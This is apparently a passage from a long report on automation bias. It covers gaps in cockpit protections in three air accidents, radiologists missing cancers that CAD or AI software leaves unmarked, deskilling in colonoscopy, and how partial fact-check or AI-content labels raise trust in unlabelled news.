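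### Fixed and shifting gaps

Some gaps in coverage are permanent, such as a spell checker's inability to flag homonyms. Others appear and disappear as the system changes mode or its sensors fail. The three accidents involved both kinds.

| Protection | When it was missing or inadequate | Gap | Sign available at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 777 automatic speed control | In HOLD | Shifting | "HOLD" on the mode display |
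| 777 low-speed alert | On approach, because Boeing designed it for cruise | Fixed | None |
| A330 limit on angle of attack | In alternate law | Shifting | An on-screen message |
| A330 stall warning | At measured speeds below 60 knots | Shifting | None, except that the sound stopped |
| Guam altitude warning | In nearly all the airspace | Fixed | The system's settings |

To allow for a fixed gap, a person only has to learn one fact once. They may still not learn it, as at Guam, where the gap was permanent and deliberate but the people it affected did not know about it. A shifting gap is harder to allow for, because the pilot has to know the rule, keep track of the current state and connect the two under pressure. The pilot flying Asiana 214 did not know the rule and did not notice the state. On Air France 447, a copilot read out the state, but the crew still failed to act on what it implied.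 Sarter and Woods saw a milder version of this problem in the three pilots who understood how the autothrottle behaves on takeoff but forgot to disconnect it. They call it inert knowledge, meaning knowledge that people can recite but do not use when it matters.

When a protection depends on the mode, it can also switch off just when it is most needed. The autothrottle went into HOLD because a pilot was hurriedly correcting a mistake, and the A330 lost its angle-of-attack limit because its speed readings had failed. In a hypothetical case, a protection could be active for 99% of flying time but cover only half of the dangerous moments, because the other half fall in the remaining 1%.

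Silence also meant different things in the two accidents. At Guam, it was continuous, and a controller had no particular reason to think about it. On Air France 447, the warning sounded for nearly a minute and then stopped, and people ordinarily take the end of an alarm as a sign that the problem is over. It is not clear from the recordings whether the pilots took it that way.

Accidents cannot show how often such gaps do harm, because investigators study the flights that ended badly. The 777 entered service in 1995 and had no fatal accident until Asiana 214. Crews must usually have avoided this combination of settings or noticed their falling speed in time.

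### Repairs, and how well they work

In two of these cases, the aircraft announced in text that a protection was lost, but that was not enough. The NTSB cited research showing that pilots often miss changes on the mode display, especially unexpected ones. Sarter and Woods suggested using sound or touch to signal changes, since pilots already have a lot to look at, and displays that show what the automation has been doing and will do next. They had not tested these ideas on their pilots, and wrote that researchers had barely begun the studies needed to give designers practical advice.

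Another approach is to remove the gap, so that safety depends less on the pilot noticing it. After Asiana 214, the NTSB asked for a special review of how the 777 controls airspeed, to help manufacturers make such systems more intuitive. It also wanted low-speed alerts suited to the phase of flight that account for the aircraft's height and the time the engines need to respond. Cox's 20-second figure is an estimate of what closing the HOLD gap might have achieved in one crash, but it comes from a reconstruction rather than a trial. Simplifying also means giving up some flexibility, because designers add modes to give pilots more options, as Boeing did with HOLD.

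Training could at least tell pilots where the gaps are. Flight Safety Foundation reports that the NTSB wanted the 777 training manual to include "an explanation and demonstration" of when the autothrottle gives no low-speed protection. The demonstration that had so impressed the Asiana captain left this out. In 2014 the NTSB also asked for a panel of experts to identify the most effective ways to train crews to use automated systems, so it evidently considered that question unsettled.

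In Sarter and Woods's experiment, five of the six trainees forgot at least once to activate a mode after entering new targets, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. But the two groups differed greatly on only three tasks, which did not include aborting a takeoff, leaving the approach mode or handling the lost glideslope. These situations are rare, and pilots can get by for years with a few familiar methods. "I never knew that I did not know this," one participant said afterwards. With only six trainees, the experiment could have missed moderate differences, but it suggests that ordinary experience is not enough and that pilots need deliberate practice in the rare modes.

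There is more concrete evidence that inspection can find fixed gaps. After the Guam crash, the FAA ordered checks of 191 altitude-warning systems in the United States. FlightGlobal reports that the checks led to the correction of software errors at three airports. But an inspector looking for faults would not have found the gap in the 777's speed control, because the autothrottle was working as Boeing had designed it.

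## Mammography: cancers that the software did not mark

Pilots can at least learn the conditions under which a cockpit protection stops working, but a radiologist reading a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) has no similar rule for telling when the software has missed a cancer.

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks areas of a mammogram that might be cancer, so that the person reading it does not overlook them. The reader still judges whether an area looks suspicious enough to recall the woman for further tests. One early program, R2 ImageChecker, marked around 90% of cancers in its first evaluations, but it also placed about two marks on the average mammogram. Most women who attend screening are healthy, so readers spent much of their time dismissing marks.

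The software can miss a cancer by putting no marks on the mammogram or by marking only areas away from the cancer. In the second case, the reader still has a reason to look closely at the mammogram, though at the wrong area.

In a British trial of ImageChecker, 50 readers judged 180 cases, 60 of them cancers, once with the software's marks and once without. On average, the marks changed neither the readers' sensitivity (the share of cancers they recalled) nor their specificity (the share of healthy women they did not recall). But the software had missed only about 16 of the cancers, too few to show how readers respond when it misses one.

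### Twenty readers with marks and nineteen without

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, assembled 60 new cases. Half were cancers, and the software had missed 20 of those 30. Twenty readers from the earlier trial judged the cases with the software's marks and recalled 52% of the cancers, compared with 76% in the trial. The new cancers might have been harder to detect, so Alberdi and colleagues gave the same cases to 19 other readers without the marks. Those readers recalled 68% of the cancers.

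| Cases | Number | Recalled by readers with marks | Recalled by readers without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marked only elsewhere | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no marks | 9 | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy, marked | 12 | 8% | 13% |
| Healthy, no marks | 18 | 6% | 12% |

The poor result is partly explained by how hard these cancers were to detect, since even readers without the software recalled fewer than half of those it had left unmarked. Six experienced readers later re-examined the cancers knowing where each one was, and their answers suggested that six of the 30 were probably invisible on a mammogram. Without those six, readers with the software recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers and readers without it recalled 54%. The gap was slightly smaller but still highly significant.

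Alberdi and colleagues could not assign readers to the two groups at random because they planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results. Twelve of the 20 readers who saw the software's marks were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 who did not. The rest were mostly radiographers and breast clinicians.

The readers with marks recalled fewer cases in every row of the table, including the correctly marked cancers, where the software should have helped. Because the rows start from very different levels, it is convenient to compare them by the odds of a recall (recalls divided by non-recalls). With the six invisible cancers left out, the odds for unmarked cancers were 0.42 times as high among readers with marks as among the others. The ratio was 0.47 both for correctly marked cancers and for healthy women with no marks. The pattern would be much the same if the readers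 with marks were simply more reluctant to recall anyone.

The software might have caused that reluctance. It had marked at least 29 healthy cases in each set of the earlier trial but only 12 in the new set, so readers saw far fewer marks than they were used to. They had also learned that unmarked cases were usually healthy, because each earlier set had contained only one or two unmarked cancers. The new set had nine. No one told the readers about the change, and few seem to have noticed it. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, five thought the marks were more useful than before because fewer were distracting.

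### The same readers with and without the software

Comparing each reader's decisions with and without the software avoids the problem of unequal groups. *CAD in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2008) did this using the paper forms from the British trial, in which every reader had seen every case both ways, in random order. The analysis excluded 14 cancers that all 50 readers had recalled both times. In the other 45 cases, an expert had identified 82 separate features of cancer, and the software had correctly marked 48 of them.

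With the software, readers were 2.0 percentage points more likely to rate a feature as suspicious if the software had correctly marked it, and 3.7 points less likely if it had not. Both changes were statistically significant. Their average, weighted by the number of features, was a fall of 0.4 points, which was not significant. The trial's finding of no effect therefore combined a gain on the cancers that the software marked with a loss on the others.

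The 3.7-point loss is much smaller than the 21 to 25 points in the 2004 comparison. Unequal groups may account for some of the difference. The two analyses also counted different things. In the analysis with the smaller loss, some cancers showed more than one feature, so an unmarked feature could belong to a cancer that the software had marked elsewhere. In the 2004 study, every unmarked cancer was on a mammogram with no marks, which is presumably more reassuring to the person reading it.

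Newer AI software has not removed the problem. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested ten readers from the British screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, the same mammograms with a commercial AI system that marked suspicious areas and scored each one. In the 14 cases where the AI had missed the cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or from ten cancers found to between five and six.

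The readers also recalled fewer healthy women whose mammograms the AI had wrongly marked. Median specificity on those 14 cases rose from 21% to 39%, so recalls fell by 18 points. As in the 2004 study, readers with software were less inclined to recall in general, although here recalls fell clearly more for the cancers the AI had missed. The AI round always came second, so any other change over the six weeks would also look like an effect of the AI. Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that the researchers also listed as limits the use of one company's software and the readers' lack of much experience working with AI.

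Long experience of reading mammograms did not prevent the loss, though it may protect readers somewhat better against explicit wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that tested for commission errors rather than omission errors. In it, 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside a suggested category that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

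### Looking less or thinking again

A missing mark could lead a reader to miss a cancer in two ways. The reader might search the mammogram less thoroughly and never see the cancer, or might see it, hesitate, and decide it is harmless because the software has not marked it.

Eye tracking gives some support to the first. When Taib and colleagues' readers looked at cancers that the AI had missed, they made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second, compared with 0.47 without AI. Fixations also became slightly shorter, from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. The researchers' abstract reports this change for healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, but AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports it for the missed cancers.

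These changes are small. Over a half-minute reading, 0.03 fewer fixations per second is about one fewer fixation, and it is hard to see how that alone could make readers miss nearly half of the cancers they had found before. The rate also doesn't show where people looked, which may matter more. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) measured this with 12 radiologists and 150 mammograms. With AI, the radiologists' gaze covered 9.5% of the breast instead of 11.1%, and they spent 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4 on the area containing the lesion. Their accuracy improved overall. The paper describes this as a more efficient search, which it is as long as the AI has marked the right place. A cancer in the part that readers skip would be easier to miss.

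Several findings point to the second route. Readers in both the British trial and the 2004 study had instructions to read the films normally before looking at the marks. If they did, the marks came too late to shorten the first search, though knowing that the software would follow might still have made them less thorough. In the trial, when readers had been unsure about a healthy woman without the software, using it tended to move them towards not recalling her. That would make sense if they treated the lack of a mark on a doubtful spot as a second opinion.

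Low scores in the newer AI system may have a similar effect even where there is a mark. AuntMinnie shows a mammogram of a healthy woman on which the AI placed three marks, two scored at 35% and one at 10%. Six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area on it without AI, but only two did with AI. The low scores may have reassured the readers, correctly in this case.

The manufacturer intended ImageChecker to help readers notice a spot, not to help them decide whether it was cancer. Using it for that decision may still be reasonable, because if software marks most cancers and leaves many healthy mammograms unmarked, the lack of a mark is evidence that a woman is healthy. Alberdi and colleagues make this point in both papers, and in the second they call "complacency" an unfortunate term for using the software this way. Even a reader who gives the evidence its proper weight will sometimes dismiss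 a cancer. Whether readers give it too much weight depends on how often the software misses cancers like the one in front of them, and they seldom know how often that is.

The two routes probably operate together, and no study here has measured how much each contributes. They need different remedies, because making a reader search carefully first will not help if the reader then changes a correct decision.

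### Which cancers the software misses

Sung Eun Song, a radiologist in Seoul, and her colleagues ran a commercial AI system on the mammograms of 1,082 women diagnosed with invasive breast cancer between 2014 and 2020. According to RSNA's *How Well Does AI Detect Invasive Breast Cancers?*, the AI missed 14% of the women's 1,097 cancers. Its miss rate was highest for hormone-receptor-positive cancers, the most common type, which often show only subtle signs. The AI was also more likely to miss cancers that were small, low-grade, in dense breast tissue or outside the usual areas of the breast.

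Radiologists judged 62% of the cancers that the AI missed to be actionable, meaning that readers had a realistic chance of catching them. These are the cancers that readers could miss by paying less attention. Radiologists had also missed about a third of the cancers that the AI missed, so people and the software have some of the same weaknesses.

*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports larger-scale data from Norway's screening programme that suggest the same overlap. The AI system Transpara gave its highest score, 10, to 87% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 45% of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one is due. A newer version raised the first figure to 94% and left the second unchanged. Some interval cancers are impossible to see at the earlier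 screening, so no software could be expected to find them then. But the newer version improved only on cancers that people were already finding. In Strigini and colleagues' invented example, such an improvement was worth little compared with one on difficult cases.

Song advises radiologists to look at the AI's output and then carefully re-examine the places where it does badly, such as dense tissue and faint calcium deposits. This would give readers an idea of where the aid is likely to fail, which Skitka's students lacked. But dense tissue is common, and most dense breasts contain no cancer, so readers would know where to look harder but not which woman's cancer the AI has missed. A Dutch study, which Allegretto describes in *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, also provides some evidence against a neat division by cancer type. Radiologists made more mistakes on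 the mammograms about which the AI was uncertain, but the researchers found no difference in the types of cancer.

Which cancers the software leaves unmarked also depends partly on its settings. It scores each suspicious area and displays a mark only if the score is above a threshold. AuntMinnie has published images of one cancer that an AI system marked at a threshold of 2.91 but not at 3.06. A reader who saw only the second image could not have told that the software had come close to marking the cancer.

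### A large trial with better results

All of these reader studies used test sets with far more cancers than ordinary screening, and two of the sets also had far more software misses. The best evidence on real screening comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with AI or to standard double reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's main results.

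In the trial, the AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to consider. Mammograms that scored 10 went to two radiologists, and the rest went to one. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and involved 44% fewer readings.

| Outcome | With AI | Double reading |
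|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers matter most here because they include cancers that screening missed and that then caused symptoms. They were 12% less common with AI, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). The trial did establish that AI-supported screening was not appreciably worse by this measure. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers of the more worrying kinds. Allegretto reports in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* that 38 interval cancers in the AI group were larger than two centimetres, compared with 48 in the other group.

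The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it should be interpreted carefully. Sensitivity here is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that were found at screening. AI increased the number found at screening by about 1.4 per 1,000 women and reduced interval cancers by about 0.2 per 1,000. So most of the extra cancers would probably not have appeared before the next screening. Some would have been found at that screening, at a later stage, and some might never have caused trouble. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, takes the more favourable view, because most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The Swedish researchers plan to follow the women through their next round of screening, which should help to settle the question.

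MASAI assigned one reader instead of two to mammograms with low AI scores. Norwegian figures from the same version of Transpara suggest that more than half of interval cancers would have had scores below 10. If using one reader had caused many extra misses among these mammograms, interval cancers in MASAI should have risen, but they did not. The single reader may have compensated by having more time, or a second reader may have added little on these mammograms. The extra cancers found among the high scores could explain this on their own only if enough of them would otherwise have become interval cancers to offset any increase.

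Older software performed less well in practice. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads*, writes that CAD was widely adopted in the United States, and insurers paid for it, before studies of hundreds of thousands of women failed to find the expected benefit. One such study, cited by Alberdi and colleagues, linked CAD to less accurate reading. MASAI is therefore evidence about one good AI system in a well-run programme, and results from other countries should show how far its findings generalise. England began a three-year trial in November 2026 that is due to include nearly 700,000 women, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

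### How a large loss and a better total can both be true

Taib and colleagues found that readers' sensitivity fell by 32 percentage points on cancers that the AI missed. The effect on overall sensitivity depends on how many cancers the AI misses. In Song's study it missed 14%. At that rate, readers would miss 4.5 more cancers in every 100, and their sensitivity on the other 86 would have to rise by about five points to make up for it. In Taib and colleagues' test set, the AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers, or 35%. At that rate, readers would miss 11 more cancers in every 100, and their sensitivity on the other 65 would have to rise by 17 points.

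| Share of cancers the AI misses | Extra misses per 100 cancers | Gain needed on the other cancers |
|---|---|---|
| 14% (Song's patients) | 4.5 | 5 points |
| 35% (Taib and colleagues' test set) | 11.2 | 17 points |

Good software seems able to produce a gain of five points, but not one of 17 points if the readers already find most of the cancers that it marks. So the same readers, with the same habits, could do worse with AI in a laboratory but better with it in a clinic. If the true loss is closer to the 3.7 points in the British trial, the gain needed in the clinic is well under one point.

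The calculation combines a loss from one study with a miss rate from another, and the two studies used different cases. It also leaves out the triage in MASAI, which has no counterpart in the laboratory studies. But it does show that MASAI's results are compatible with a substantial loss on the cancers that the AI does not flag. The women affected would tend to be those with small tumours in dense tissue, and an average over all women would not reveal the loss.

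Kristina Lång, who led the MASAI trial, told AuntMinnieEurope that her team is running the same AI on the mammograms of women in the control group, whose radiologists never saw its output. The team can then compare how well radiologists read low-scoring mammograms with and without AI. Skitka made the same comparison in a simulator, but this one uses real patients who were assigned at random.

### Colonoscopy after the AI is switched off

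Relying on the software might also affect how well doctors work without it. A study from Poland looked at this in colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI can draw a box around suspected growths. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI before and after four centres began to use it for some patients. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones.

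The comparison was observational, and critics have pointed out that the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed over the same period. A fall within a few months also does not necessarily mean that the doctors had lost any skill. They may have got used to waiting for the box, which would be easier to reverse. The doctors knew that the AI was off, so if the AI did cause the fall, knowing that a check is absent does not always restore the care that people took before they had it.

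### Attempts at a remedy

The most common advice is to read the mammogram before looking at the software's marks. Pesapane calls this the cheapest protection available. Allegretto's *Breast radiologists interested in using AI, but with a catch* reports a survey in which many radiologists preferred to see the AI's marks after finishing their own review. But Alberdi and colleagues had given their readers this instruction, and the readers with marks still did worse. Some may not have followed it, since the marks were on a sheet of paper beside the films. Those who did could still change their first decision after seeing no mark.

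A stricter version would record the first decision and not let a missing mark cancel it. The Swedish ScreenTrustCAD trial came close to this. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's results, and a high AI score sent the case to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. At that stage, the AI could add a suspicion but could not lead a radiologist to drop one. Replacing one of the two radiologists with the AI found about as many cancers as standard reading, or more, but more cases needed discussion. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reports a 38% increase in cases needing arbitration.

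That study also had a more encouraging result for cases when people see the AI's opinion. When the first reading was wrong, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision if the reading came from an AI rather than a person, so they were evidently willing to overrule software. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader (80.8% against 85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms at the threshold the researchers chose.

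The software could also show marks only when the reader asks for them. The reader would then have to finish looking, or at least become curious, before learning what the software had found. RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025) mentions studies comparing marks on request with marks shown at once, but gives no results. For now, the idea rests on the same reasoning as reading first and has the same weakness, because a reader who asks about a doubtful spot and sees no mark may well dismiss the spot.

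Lowering the threshold would reduce the number of unmarked cancers without changing what readers do about them. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI helps out with spotting interval breast cancers* gives figures for one system. At a setting that correctly cleared 96% of healthy women, it flagged 23.5% of interval cancers. At a lower threshold, which correctly cleared 89%, it flagged 35.2% and still missed nearly two thirds, while the number of false marks rose from 48 to 109.

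Taib and colleagues favour setting the software to miss fewer cancers, arguing that readers can dismiss false marks. Their own readers did so, but in the British trial a false mark made readers 4.9 points more likely to rate a healthy area as suspicious, a bigger effect than a correct mark had on cancers. Taib and colleagues also want vendors to avoid adding marks, because readers took a median of 34 seconds over cases with four or more marks and 25 seconds over cases with none. These two requests conflict unless the algorithm improves, because lowering the threshold on existing software produces more marks.

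A lower threshold might also make each remaining miss more dangerous. When the software leaves fewer cancers unmarked, readers have more reason to trust an unmarked mammogram, so they are more likely to dismiss a cancer that the software misses. Total misses could still fall, as they did in the arithmetic above when the AI missed a smaller share of cancers.

Software could instead show how reliable its reading of each mammogram is, so that readers would know to trust a lack of marks less on a difficult image than on an easy one. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, reports on such a system, presented in December 2026, with a sensitivity of 93%. That figure covers cancers in general, so it does not measure whether readers who see the warning find more of the cancers that the AI has missed, which is the test that matters for reliance. The warning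 could help with those cancers only if the AI was uncertain about them.

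## News headlines: what readers infer when only some are labelled false

Whether a radiologist is right to be reassured by a mammogram with no software marks depends on how often the software misses cancers. People reading news on a social media site are in a similar position if the site labels some false stories. Facebook began doing this in December 2016, when it added "Disputed" tags to stories that outside fact-checkers had debunked. Inventing a story takes much less time than checking one, so fact-checkers could not check every false story. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) showed in *The Implied Truth Effect* that tagging some false headlines makes readers slightly more inclined to believe headlines without tags.

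This reliance works differently from that in Skitka's simulator, where students probably missed events because they were not watching the gauges. People reading the news do look at the false headline, but they find it more believable because it has no label.

### What a missing label is worth

Suppose a reader sees 200 headlines, 100 true and 100 false. Fact-checkers examine half of each kind and misjudge one in ten, so they label 45 false headlines and five true ones as false. That leaves 95 true and 55 false headlines without a label. The probability that an unlabelled headline is true is therefore 95/150, or about 0.63, up from 0.5 before any checking. For a labelled headline, it is 0.1.

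Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the same answer for any starting point. If p is the probability that a headline is true before the reader looks for a label, c is the share of headlines checked and e is the checkers' error rate, then

P(true | no label) = p(1 − ce) / [p(1 − ce) + (1 − p)(1 − c(1 − e))]

Here 1 − ce is the chance that a true headline goes unlabelled (0.95 in the example), and 1 − c(1 − e) is the chance that a false one does (0.55). As long as checkers are right more often than wrong, true headlines go unlabelled more often than false ones, so the absence of a label should raise a reader's belief in a headline. Pennycook and colleagues built a model of this kind and concluded that even a perfectly rational reader would show the implied truth effect.

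The inference is sound if the reader knows how many headlines the checkers examine, but it misleads readers who overestimate that number. In the table below, half of the headlines are again true and checkers again err one time in ten.

| Share checked | Reader's estimate of that share | Belief in an unlabelled headline | Average belief in all false headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 50% | 50% |
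| 50% | 50% | 63% | 39% |
| 10% | 10% | 52% | 48% |
| 10% | 50% | 63% | 59% |

A reader with the right estimate believes false headlines less on average, even though the unlabelled ones gain credibility. If the estimate is wrong, the labels do net harm. The reader could notice the mistake because only 5% of headlines would carry a label instead of the expected 25%, but few labels could also mean that few headlines are false.

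Knowing the overall share of headlines checked is not enough if checkers avoid certain kinds of claim. Suppose half of headlines are easy to check and half are hard, and checkers examine 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones. They still check 50% overall, but an unlabelled headline is now true 77% of the time if it is easy to check and only 54% if it is hard. A reader who applies the average of 63% to both will trust the hard ones too much.

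Something similar happens on X, where users write and rate corrections called Community Notes. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) found that notes appeared on 9.4% of implausible claims that were easy to check and 5.9% of those that were hard to check. At the same level of difficulty, more plausible claims were less likely to get a note. Claims that were harder to check also tended to be more plausible, so plausible claims are overrepresented among the false posts without notes.

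### Two experiments with headlines

In their first study, Pennycook and colleagues showed 24 political headlines, half of them false, to 5,271 Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. One group saw the tag "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on six of the 12 false headlines, chosen at random. The other group saw no tags. On a scale from 0 to 1, the group without tags gave false headlines an average accuracy rating of 0.220. The group with tags gave tagged false headlines an average of 0.187 and untagged ones 0.229. True headlines, which never had a tag, averaged 0.530 in the group without tags and 0.542 in the group with them.

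These changes are small, perhaps because many participants did not notice or understand the tag. Of those who answered a question about untagged headlines, 21.5% thought fact-checkers had verified them.

On average, the extra trust was justified. Twelve of the 18 untagged headlines were true, compared with 12 of all 24, so the absence of a tag was evidence that a headline was true. That evidence was misleading for the six untagged headlines that were false.

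The second study asked 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing. It included only people who said they were willing to share political content. Instead of the discreet tag, it used "FALSE" stamped in red across the picture. Each participant saw 16 true and 16 false headlines. One group saw no stamps, a second saw "FALSE" on 12 of the false headlines, and a third also saw "TRUE" on 12 of the true ones. The last two rows of the table combine stamped and unstamped headlines, weighted by the number of each.

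| Headlines people would consider sharing | No stamps | "FALSE" only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, stamped | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, unstamped | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, stamped | – | – | 46.0% |
| True, unstamped | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| All false | 29.8% | 21.1% | 17.0% |
| All true | 40.9% | 44.5% | 43.3% |

When only false headlines had stamps, people's willingness to share the four false ones without a stamp rose by 6.4 percentage points. Having no stamp increased willingness to share a headline about as much as a "TRUE" stamp did in the third group.

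The instructions told everyone that the fact-checking site Snopes had checked 75% of the headlines. They also told the second group that a headline without a stamp was either unchecked or checked and found true. When asked afterwards, 38.3% of that group said that headlines without a stamp had been verified. If Snopes had checked three quarters of the true headlines, 12 of the 20 without a stamp would have passed a check, so their answer had some basis. The experiment therefore shows that people infer verification from a missing stamp, but it does not show that they draw this inference too strongly.

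### How much coverage the labels need

In both studies, the warnings did more good than harm because they covered at least half of the false headlines. With lower coverage, the harm could be greater. In the first study, a warning lowered a false headline's rating by 0.033 and the absence of one raised the rating by 0.009, so the two effects would cancel out if about 21% of false headlines had warnings. In the second, the corresponding changes in willingness to share were 13.7 and 6.4 points, so the break-even point is about 32%. Pennycook and colleagues give a figure of one third.

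The aid in Skitka's simulator needed to announce about 75% of events to be worth having. Headline labels can be worth having at lower coverage because a missing label changes readers' judgements only slightly.

These break-even figures assume that a missing label has the same effect however rare labels are. By Bayes' rule, it should have less effect when readers know that few headlines are checked, a possibility Pennycook and colleagues acknowledge. Their participants saw warnings on half or three quarters of the false headlines, so the results don't show how people would respond to a feed in which only one false story in 20 has a warning. This is probably the most important gap in the evidence. Sparse labels do little harm if people adjust their estimates, but could make matters worse if people assume that a site with any labels checks most of what it shows.

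Tags can also arrive late. Pennycook and colleagues cite a leaked 2017 email indicating that Facebook took more than three days to tag a story after fact-checkers had disputed it. During those days, when many people would be forming their first impression of the story, it could seem more credible because older stories had tags and it did not.

### Making silence mean "not checked"

The "TRUE" stamps in the second study were meant to remove the ambiguity of a missing label. If checkers label everything they examine, the unlabelled headlines are those they have not reached. A true headline and a false one are equally likely to be among them, so a missing label is no evidence of accuracy or inaccuracy. Jeon's release gate, described earlier, needed a similar fix, a third verdict for checks that had produced no result.

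The repair also worked for headlines. With both stamps in use, people were slightly less willing, instead of more willing, to share unstamped false headlines than the group without stamps (26.9% against 29.8%). The share who thought unstamped headlines had been verified fell from 38.3% to 16.0%.

Under Bayes' rule, the effect should disappear but not reverse. The reversal may be due to contrast, since an unstamped headline may look worse beside others stamped "TRUE". Contrast could also explain part of the original effect, because the same headline may look better beside others stamped "FALSE". Participants' answers about what a missing stamp meant favour inference as the explanation, but the experiment cannot rule out that both contribute.

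But the remedy made people less willing to share true stories that no one had checked. They were willing to share 35.2% of these, compared with 40.9% when there were no stamps at all. A small local paper whose reports fact-checkers never examine might lose readers as a result. Fact-checkers would also have less time for false stories because they would have to confirm true ones. A site could avoid this extra work by writing "not checked" on everything its checkers had not examined, but these experiments did not test such a label.

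It is also unclear how long the benefit of a "TRUE" label lasts. *Assessing How Fact‐Checks Influence Accuracy and Consensus Judgments* (2026) notes that the effects of correcting false claims often fade within days or weeks, and that researchers have paid much less attention to the lasting effects of confirming true ones.

### Attempts to find the effect again

An experiment from May 2017 sometimes leads people to doubt the implied truth effect. In *Real Solutions for Fake News?*, Clayton, Blair and colleagues (2021) showed nine headlines to people recruited through Mechanical Turk. Six were false, and in some groups four of those six were tagged either "Disputed" or "Rated false". Ratings of the two untagged false headlines rose by 0.02 points on a four-point scale when the other four were tagged "Disputed", and by 0.04 when they were tagged "Rated false". Neither increase was statistically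 significant.

But Pennycook and colleagues' first study had found a gain of about 0.03 on the same scale. Clayton and colleagues say their experiment was too imprecise to detect an effect that small. Their result is compatible with no effect or with one several times larger than 0.03.

Clayton and colleagues found a larger benefit from the tags than Pennycook and colleagues did. "Disputed" lowered a false headline's rating by 0.24 points and "Rated false" by 0.34, whereas the first study by Pennycook and colleagues implies a drop of about 0.1 for "Disputed". If Clayton and colleagues' estimates are right, tags would break even at a coverage of around 10%. At the upper end of their margin of error for the effect of missing tags, the break-even coverage would be a little over 30%, close to the figure from Pennycook and colleagues.

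Clayton and colleagues also tested a general warning that some news is misleading, with tips on how to spot it. When no headlines had tags, the warning lowered belief in false headlines by only 0.08 points and belief in true ones by 0.12. When some false headlines carried "Rated false" tags, the warning no longer reduced belief in true ones. A general warning is therefore a poor substitute for telling readers which headlines have been checked.

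Many other experiments have tested warning labels, but usually with a large share of the false posts labelled. *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (Martel and Rand, 2024) combined 21 such experiments, with 14,133 participants in total. Results like these support labelling itself, but the implied truth effect should matter least to the overall outcome when few false posts are left unlabelled.

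Evidence from real platforms mostly concerns the posts that receive a label. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) estimated that a note on X cut the further growth in reposts by 55% for right-leaning posts and 42% for left-leaning ones. These effects are much larger than those found in most survey experiments. To measure implied truth on X, researchers would have to compare how users treat posts without notes when other posts in their feeds have notes and when none do. That would be hard without the platform's cooperation.

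### Labels on AI-generated images

Labels for AI-generated content raise the same problem on a larger scale. *Transparency Is Not the Same as Truth* (Koltermann, 2026) reported in June that the European Union's AI Act would require platforms to label certain kinds of AI-generated content from August. Platforms find such content through detection software, information embedded in the file, or disclosure by the person posting it, and each method misses some. Unlike a fact-check, the label shows only how an image was made, not whether the claim beside it is true.

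*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* describes the largest test of the effect so far, two experiments in which 11,044 people judged political news posts. When only some AI-generated images had labels, people were more likely to think that the unlabelled images were authentic. The labels also reduced belief in the labelled posts, even when their claims were true.

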